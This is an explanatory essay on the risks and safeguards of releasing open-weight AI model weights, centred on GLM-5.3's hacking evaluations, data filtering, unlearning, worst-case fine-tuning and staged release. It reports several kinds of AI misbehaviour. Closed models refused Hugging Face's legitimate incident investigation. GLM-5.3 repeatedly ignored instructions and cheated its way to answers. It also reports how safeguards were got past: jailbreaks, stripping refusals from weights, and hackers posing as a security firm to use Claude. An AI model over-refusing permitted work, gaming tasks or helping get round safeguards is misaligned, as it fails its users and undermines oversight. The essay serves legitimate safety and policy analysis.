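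Closed models now also lead in attacking much better-protected networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network built without a deliberate way in for attackers in every completed run. If open models took four to seven months to match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, they would do so between January and April 2027. They could take longer. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match the larger jumps closed models had made since April. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

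## Does releasing weights make misuse more likely?

Releasing weights makes some misuse easier, but how much extra harm follows is harder to establish. The argument against releasing a capable model has five premises:

- The model has a dangerous ability, such as writing exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer).
- Its safeguards do not survive the release.
- Nobody can monitor the people who use it, or ban them.
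- Attackers have no equally good alternative.
- Defenders gain less from the release than attackers do.

Releasing a model's weights would add little harm if attackers already had something as good, and it could even reduce harm if defenders gained more than attackers. The best-documented test case for these premises is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026 and several outside organisations have since evaluated.

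### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The word "emergent" wrongly suggests that the hacking ability appeared by itself, if Axios' account is correct.

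Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. According to the website traeai, which quotes the announcement, Z.ai said the model's abilities could help defenders find and fix weaknesses sooner but also created "clear dual-use risks". The company released the weights later that month.

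Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic, which had given its own hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to trusted defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that it says its models have found, over 1,000 of them serious. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run.

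Baptista and Chen also describe three protections that Z.ai added: a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement. Z.ai's delay gave its partners two weeks to find and fix flaws, but no protection against flaws found later.

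### What the evaluators found

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Finding new ones is much harder. As noze points out, the paper introducing CyberGym reports 759 crashes, of which people confirmed only nine as previously unknown flaws.

Among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came third, behind the same two closed models. ExploitBench gives a model a flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai combined everything the model achieved on each task across three versions of the test, then averaged the results over 41 tasks. A model can therefore score well without completing many exploits.

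In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic published a more detailed and more critical assessment on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do. The table shows the main test results from Anthropic, as reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), and from the security company Irregular.

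| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Take full control of how a program runs | 4% of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| Irregular | Carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

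The Chrome test doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview is better. Their success rates differ by 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 2.3 points that we would expect if the attempts were independent. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, so the result fits CAISI's estimate of the lag. Closed models had improved further by then, as Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show.

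Anthropic also had its researchers work alongside the model. In one session GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. In another test the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researcher was a professional, so the test does not show that a beginner could do the same.

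Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated attempts, and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. People have also removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3's weights and circulated altered copies.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments see open models as dangerous. But other evaluators support Anthropic's main findings. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular tested the weights as Z.ai published them and met no refusals. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October, in which GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits. Anthropic is the only source for the exact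 rate at which it got past the safeguards.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings, and it does not appear to have published a detailed reply to Anthropic. Its justification is still its August argument that defenders need these tools too.

### Would the ability work outside a test?

Success in a test can exaggerate what a model could do to a real target. Irregular hid flaws in copies of open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Its review found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs. A model that has memorised the original program can look for what has changed. This would not help an attacker find a flaw that was in the program from the start, because the memorised version would contain it too.

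Memory matters much less in the Chrome test, where the model receives a flaw and has to write an exploit for it. This is closer to a common kind of crime, in which attackers use published flaws against people who have not updated their software. A success rate of 12 per cent may be enough for these attackers, because they lose little when an attempt fails on their own computer, and the failure alerts nobody.

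GLM-5.3 tends to break rules, which makes it less dependable for both attackers and defenders. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. This might not matter to a criminal who only wants the answer, but it would matter if the model ignored an instruction to stay hidden.

### Can anyone still stop a user?

Jailbreaks, or prompts that get around a model's refusals, also work on closed models. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, but added that people who run any open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

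In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards of open-weight models "effectively meaningless". This is fair for a skilled attacker with suitable hardware but too strong for everyone else. A casual user who types a harmful request into an unaltered model may still get a refusal, which may be enough to deter them.

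Hardware also limits how many people escape monitoring. Even GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people who use the GLM-5.3 models rent access from a hosting company. That company can filter requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic can. But a user banned by one host can try another.

Well-funded criminals can run open-weight models themselves, without a hosting company. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that privately run agents could transform cybercrime because they can help with many tasks at once. He imagines criminals managing teams of agents that break into a network, stay there and spread, while the criminals check on them occasionally. Such a group may value privacy more than having the strongest model, since Anthropic or OpenAI would keep a record of its activity and could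 close its account in the middle of an attack.

### How to measure marginal risk

Counting the criminals who use an open model would overstate the harm caused by its release. If 1,000 criminals use a new model but 900 of them could have done as much damage with an older one, the release made a difference to only 100.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating this difference, which they call marginal risk. It has six steps:

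1. Identify the threat: who would attack, with what resources, and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would occur without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models, search engines and other existing tools.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

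They used the steps to review earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and concluded that the research was not good enough to determine how much risk open models added. Much of it showed that a model could help with something harmful without examining whether people could get the same help elsewhere.

A small criminal group with some programming skill might want to exploit a newly published browser flaw before people install the update. Such attacks were common long before language models, and groups that couldn't write an exploit could buy one. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using such a model. Existing defences include automatic updates and software that detects intruders.

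The best evidence of added risk comes from comparing GLM-5.3 with what was available before. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous open model, failed every task in the Anthropic test, while GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent. The strongest closed models could do more, but only trusted users can get them without safeguards. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have given this group a capability it could not easily get elsewhere.

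That advantage shrinks as other open models improve, because once several can do the same job, withholding one more would protect few people. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that the testing company Vals later had models carry out multi-stage attacks on imitation corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 81 per cent for Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

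Defenders can adapt by fixing flaws faster, and the same models can help them do it. The main uncertainty is how much an attacking group's own skill matters. Nobody appears to have run a trial in which some moderately skilled people attempt these attacks with GLM-5.3 and others with their earlier tools. The release probably raised the risk from such groups, but the tests do not show by how much.

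Suppose someone with no laboratory training wants an open model to help them produce a dangerous virus. Without a model, they could still read scientific papers and search the internet, but they would lack practical skill, equipment and materials. Existing defences include controls on dangerous samples and the checks that many companies make before selling synthetic DNA.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial of closed models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how 153 beginners performed on harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically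 significant. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers later estimated that the effect of having models on a typical task was between a 26 per cent reduction in success and a 2.6-fold increase.

So the trial found no clear benefit but did not rule out a large one. It also used models from mid-2025, which newer open models have surpassed. Defenders would find it harder to adapt than they do with software, because nobody can distribute a vaccine overnight as they can a browser update. The evidence for added risk is weaker here than for hacking, but the possible harm is far greater, so a cautious developer might still reasonably hold back a model.

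Whether a release seems to add much risk can depend on what it is compared with. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as good as possible at biology, and found that existing open models came close to matching it on most tests. Compared with those models, the release added little. But every later developer can make the same argument, and small increases add up. If each of five releases raised the chance of a successful attack by 10 per cent over the one before, each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the chance would have risen by 61 per cent overall. Kapoor and colleagues' method works for a single release, but a government worried about the whole series would need to compare today's risk with the risk before the first release.

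### Recorded misuse

The best-documented attack using a language model involved a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group working for the Chinese state. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences, and they broke into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

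The hackers' use of Anthropic's closed model is a serious objection to the idea that closed models are safe, but monitoring also allowed Anthropic to respond. It investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts it found and warned the affected organisations. If the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, no developer would have seen them, although the targets might still have noticed the intrusion.

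According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The disclosure shows that some people seek this kind of help, but it doesn't show that Claude brought them any closer to a weapon.

There is much less evidence about open language models. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. But an open agent framework can run on a closed model, so the attack may not have involved open weights. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an "AI-powered hack" that took some services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline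 for days, but does not name the model.

The number of known cases doesn't reliably show which kind of model criminals prefer. Developers of closed models can search their own records for abuse, and Anthropic publishes some of what it finds. Nobody has similar records for models that people run privately. More reports of abuse involving Claude than GLM may mean only that Anthropic was able to look for it.

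The evidence of misuse is much clearer for open image models. People who want to make sexual images of children can download an image generator, train it further and run it at home, where no company can see the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, examined one dark-web forum in 2023 and counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted in a single month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity found that offenders relied on freely available software that works offline. It has since reported a rise in AI-generated abuse videos, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, though it is unclear from that count which models produced them.

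The misuse argument is strongest for AI-generated child abuse images. Making them takes no expert skill, and the safeguards on open models are easy to remove, whereas closed image services can block requests and report customers. Abuse images existed before AI, but an offender can now make new ones of a particular child without meeting that child. Defenders gain almost nothing, because a better image generator does not help anyone protect the child. The argument does not apply directly to hacking, where the same ability can help an attacker find a flaw or help a defender find and fix it.

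### What defenders gain

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face's staff wanted to reverse-engineer the code involved in the attack. Closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, refused to help because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attempt to write an exploit. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2.

The safeguards' response was understandable, because an investigator and an attacker can ask for exactly the same analysis. A closed developer can tell them apart only by knowing who is asking, which is the purpose of registration. Hugging Face might have got help from a closed model if it had already had the right kind of access, but a company that has just had a break-in can't wait long for approval. Hugging Face also has a strong interest in open models, which are its main business, but its difficulty was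 practical, and smaller companies with fewer contacts at Anthropic or OpenAI could easily face it too.

In a letter that July, more than 70 companies acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged governments not to prohibit them, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The signatories included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. Several signatories sell chips or cloud computing, and so gain from wider use of open models.

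Anthropic's alternative is to give the strongest models to selected defenders first, with the drawback that Anthropic decides who counts as a defender. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners who received Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. That is over four times as many as Z.ai says its models have found, and Anthropic did not have to give the model to anyone else. Both counts come from the companies and may use different standards, but they weaken the claim that defenders benefit only when everyone has the weights.

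Low prices also help both defenders and attackers. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no security budget, and a cheap open model could be the only affordable way to scan the program regularly. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that advanced hacking was becoming dramatically cheaper and more accessible.

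Finding a flaw helps defenders only if users install the fix, while an attacker needs just one computer that still has the flaw. Defenders therefore do best with software that updates itself, such as a modern browser, and worst with old hospital or factory systems that nobody updates any more. A new way of finding flaws in those old systems helps attackers, and the owners can do little except disconnect the machines. After AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take legacy systems offline.

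## What can a developer do before releasing weights?

A developer gives up most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, so it has to do most of its safety work beforehand. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, try to make the model's safeguards harder to remove, test what an attacker could turn the model into, and give a few people access before everyone else. None of these techniques is mature. Casper and colleagues set out 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer. Four are about testing, and three each are about training data, training methods, staged release and tracing copies after release.

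### Filtering the training data

If a model never reads about a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject almost from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

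Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90 per cent of the text passed this stage. A small language model then judged the rest, to keep harmless documents such as a news report about a flu outbreak. This second stage took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped everything the word list caught, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents.

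The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when random guessing should score 25, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

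The researchers then tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues put their resistance at more than ten times that of the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

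Even so, 10,000 steps would not stop a determined attacker, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training text may be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much work it would take to make a truly dangerous dataset.

Filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with a 30th of the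 computing power. Both effects grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on protein sequences. But Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as Rathi and Radford's largest model, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes tested to apply to it.

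### Where filtering falls short

OpenAI got a much less encouraging result with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training the model. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had made no clear difference.

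This result is weak evidence about whether strict filtering works, although Casper and colleagues cite it as a case of ineffective filtering. OpenAI kept about half of several datasets, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. Important facts usually appear in many documents, so a model can still learn them from half the collection. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. The result does show that a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data means little without details. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the large developers that mention such filtering explain precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

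Search is a more serious problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer. Someone who connects a filtered model to a browser could therefore restore some of what the developer removed, without changing the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where someone might need to find, compare and combine dozens of papers. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and a model that lacks knowledge of a field might also search it less well, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

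Filtering seems to work for dangerous specialised facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but it works less well for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with abuse to recognise and refuse it. Hacking skills are even harder to filter out because they overlap with ordinary programming, which many customers want. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, which no filter would have prevented.

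Filtering mistakes are expensive, too, because a developer may not discover a failure until the end of a long training run and could then have to start again. The filter also has to work in every language in the training data.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

If a model has already learned something dangerous, the developer can try to remove that knowledge, which researchers call "unlearning". One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity but ordinary text does not. Tamper-resistant training aims to make it harder for later fine-tuning to restore what the developer suppressed. Some versions simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training.

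These methods have a poor record. Casper and colleagues write that the inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other researchers attack the same models, even the best fail after several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. More resistant methods tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

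This is probably because unlearning hides knowledge without removing it from the weights. If the knowledge were gone, restoring it should take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it, but it takes far less. Developers might do better to apply the same kind of training much earlier, before the knowledge has formed.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medicine as the stand-in subject. They removed medical documents from the training data, but brought some of them back as examples of what the model should not learn. Ordinary training moves the weights θ in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error, or loss, L. In simplified form:

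θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)

The symbol ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one in the opposite direction, using the medical text:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(removed text)

The number c controls how strong this push is. The table shows results for their largest models, which had about a billion parameters. The middle column shows how much medical text an attacker needed before the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

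| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Increase in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

With suppression during training, the attack took about 20 times the resources it took against filtering alone, compared with only 1.5 times for ordinary unlearning. Suppression also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, a related subject that the researchers wanted it to retain.

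The figure for filtering alone is far below the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical articles, and a model can partly learn to do this by picking up how such articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models, which were also larger, could answer questions on a different subject. The ranking of the methods in the table is therefore more useful than the absolute numbers. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, which isn't hard to collect when the text is as easy to find as medical research.

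O'Brien and colleagues also tried to fill the gap with false information by having a language model rewrite biology papers with errors and adding the results to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the real questions.

Combining methods works better than using one alone. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to a model trained on filtered data, it stopped answering dangerous questions even when the prompt included the relevant paper. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the paper in the prompt defeated every defence the researchers tried.

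Reviewers largely agree on what this evidence shows. Casper and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether developers can make models resistant enough to tampering to create a meaningful barrier, since an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available and treat tamper resistance as an unsolved problem. These assessments are not fully independent, because Casper and O'Brien led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments and also worked on the review of open problems, and Casper commented on a draft by Tse and colleagues. Later experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Glarou and Jaggi separately support filtering over unlearning.

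### Testing the worst case

Attackers can change an open-weight model, so a test of the published version may badly underestimate the danger. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the published gpt-oss model scored zero on a set of long-answer questions because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and trained it further, it scored higher than human experts.

Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They made one copy of the model as capable as they could in biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another as capable as they could in hacking, with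 practice on 264 security puzzles.

They compared the altered copies with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which attackers could already download, and with the closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in making a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was presumably below that level too.

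In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and did worse on OpenAI's three other tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On four more tests, which the non-profit SecureBio helped run, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

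The hacking results were weaker. Extra training made little difference, and the altered model still performed worse than o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not improve its results. It failed mostly because of general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

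OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do with biology but would not substantially advance the most dangerous abilities, which helped it decide to publish the weights. The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give those models the same extra training. However, the estimate of absolute danger could be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their agent software simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

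Test results also become outdated while the weights stay in circulation, because an attacker in 2027 can apply better training methods and a better agent framework to the same file. The hacking result is already out of date as a guide to open models in general, since GLM-5.3 completed some of Irregular's simulated attacks a year later.

Few developers appear to do this kind of testing. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Cost is one obstacle, because a small laboratory can't spend a million dollars attacking its own model. Developers also have no standard set of attacks to run, so they can choose ones they expect their models to withstand. Most researchers test fine-tuning, although compressing a model or merging it with another can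 weaken its safeguards too.

### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release lets a developer learn from real use before deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The developer might first offer the model through its own service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if no alarming problems appear. Z.ai did a short version of this when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

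Giving vetted researchers early access might catch faults that tests miss, such as the flattery in GPT-4o. It also gives defenders a head start. But the protection ends when the developer publishes the weights. A developer that sets a release date in advance, and publishes whatever the researchers find, gains little besides time. And if the researchers receive the weights themselves, one careless recipient can end the process early by leaking them.

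Casper and colleagues describe technical ways to share a model without handing over a usable copy. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest on their computers. This slows the model down, and in small models attackers have easily reconstructed the missing part. A developer could also tie the model to particular secure chips, but few people have them. Finally, it could encrypt the model so that a computer can run it without decrypting it, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

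### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published a framework for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Tse and colleagues, who wrote it, limit it to models whose dangerous abilities approach those of the strongest models, so most of the models on Hugging Face fall outside it. They ask developers to consider four things together:

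- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, and who can oversee them. For an open-weight model the developer has to assume almost any setting.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues separate ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources like those of an AI company.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model could do after a capable attacker has modified it, not what it does as published.
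- **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent the harm or recover from it, for example by fixing software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release is unacceptable when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be safe to publish in one year and unsafe in another.

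The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further protection, so the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. The limits for the red zone come from a broader framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

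The yellow zone is the hardest to apply, because developers usually manage this level of risk with external safeguards, which an open release removes. Tse and colleagues therefore prefer to ask which form of access is suitable, not just whether to publish. So a developer should not move a model from restricted access to full release merely because time has passed, but only if something has changed, such as the model, the available defences or what attackers can already get elsewhere.

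### One model in the three zones

Suppose a company has trained Heron, a model with 400 billion parameters. On a test of practical virology, Heron scores 5 per cent because it refuses most of the questions. The company then fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would, and the copy scores 60 per cent. The best existing open model scores 50 per cent after similar fine-tuning, and the best closed model scores 70 per cent.

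If the company publishes Heron, people could use it anywhere, and nobody could monitor them all. Few could run such a large model at home, but a professional team could remove its safeguards and upload the result for others to rent or download. The company should therefore judge Heron by the score of 60, not 5. Society's defences, such as checks on DNA orders, are uneven. If 60 is below the red limit, the company might reasonably put Heron in the yellow zone.

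The company offers Heron through its own service and lets a few biosecurity laboratories examine the weights. The laboratories confirm that the altered copy gives useful help with difficult experiments. The company could now keep Heron closed or retrain it on strictly filtered data. If the same attack then scores only 30 per cent, well below the scores of models people can already download, the company has a good argument for the green zone. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after a change like this, and the company should also check how well the new version uses a browser.

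Tse and colleagues begin their assessment before training because retraining a model after finding that the first dataset was wrong is very expensive. A company would save most of that money by considering release before it starts training.

The company could also wait. If a competitor publishes an open model that scores 60, Heron would no longer add much, even though it would be as dangerous as before. Because small increases add up, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the overall trend periodically. They do not say how large an increase is too large, or how to weigh a rise in ability against an improvement in DNA screening. They call for a "holistic judgment", so two careful reviewers could put Heron in different zones based on the same results.

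### Who checks the developer?

The developer mostly checks itself. Tse and colleagues recommend internal risk committees, detailed documentation and access for outside auditors, but they name no outside body that would confirm a model's zone or stop a release. The company that wants to publish Heron would choose the attacks, interpret the scores and decide whether the model had passed.

They reserve their strictest treatment, which includes a third-party audit, for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. A model that equals the best closed ones needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and a model well below them needs less. If open models continue to trail by several months, almost none will get the strictest treatment. But the results for GLM-5.3 suggest that a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

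Z.ai has an obvious interest in rules that allow it to keep publishing weights, though it deserves some credit for helping to write a framework that could rule out publishing them. But the framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged access without saying which zone the model was in. By the time the framework appeared, people were already sharing copies of the model without its safeguards. Under the framework's own reasoning, safeguards that weak should count for almost nothing, and the case for release would have to rest on the benefit to defenders and on what attackers could already do.

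Some developers also have legal duties. Tse and colleagues note that, under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful open models are expected to test them and report serious incidents. Hubs can also refuse to host a model.

Outsiders can also run their own tests once the weights are public. CAISI, Irregular and Anthropic examined GLM-5.3 this way, but CAISI and Anthropic published results in September, weeks after the release. If testers find that a published model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only that the rest of society prepare for it.

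## Does openness make a model easier to audit?

An auditor checks a developer's claims about a model and looks for problems that the developer missed or did not disclose. Publishing the weights makes this easier because auditors can run more kinds of tests without needing the developer's permission. But the weights alone leave many questions unanswered. Nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code, and most developers withhold the training data, which would help answer some of those questions.

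### Three levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers, as any customer can. "White-box" access adds the weights, so the auditor can also observe the model's internal activity, fine-tune it, and calculate which prompts are most likely to make it fail. "Outside-the-box" access adds information about how the developer made and tested the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

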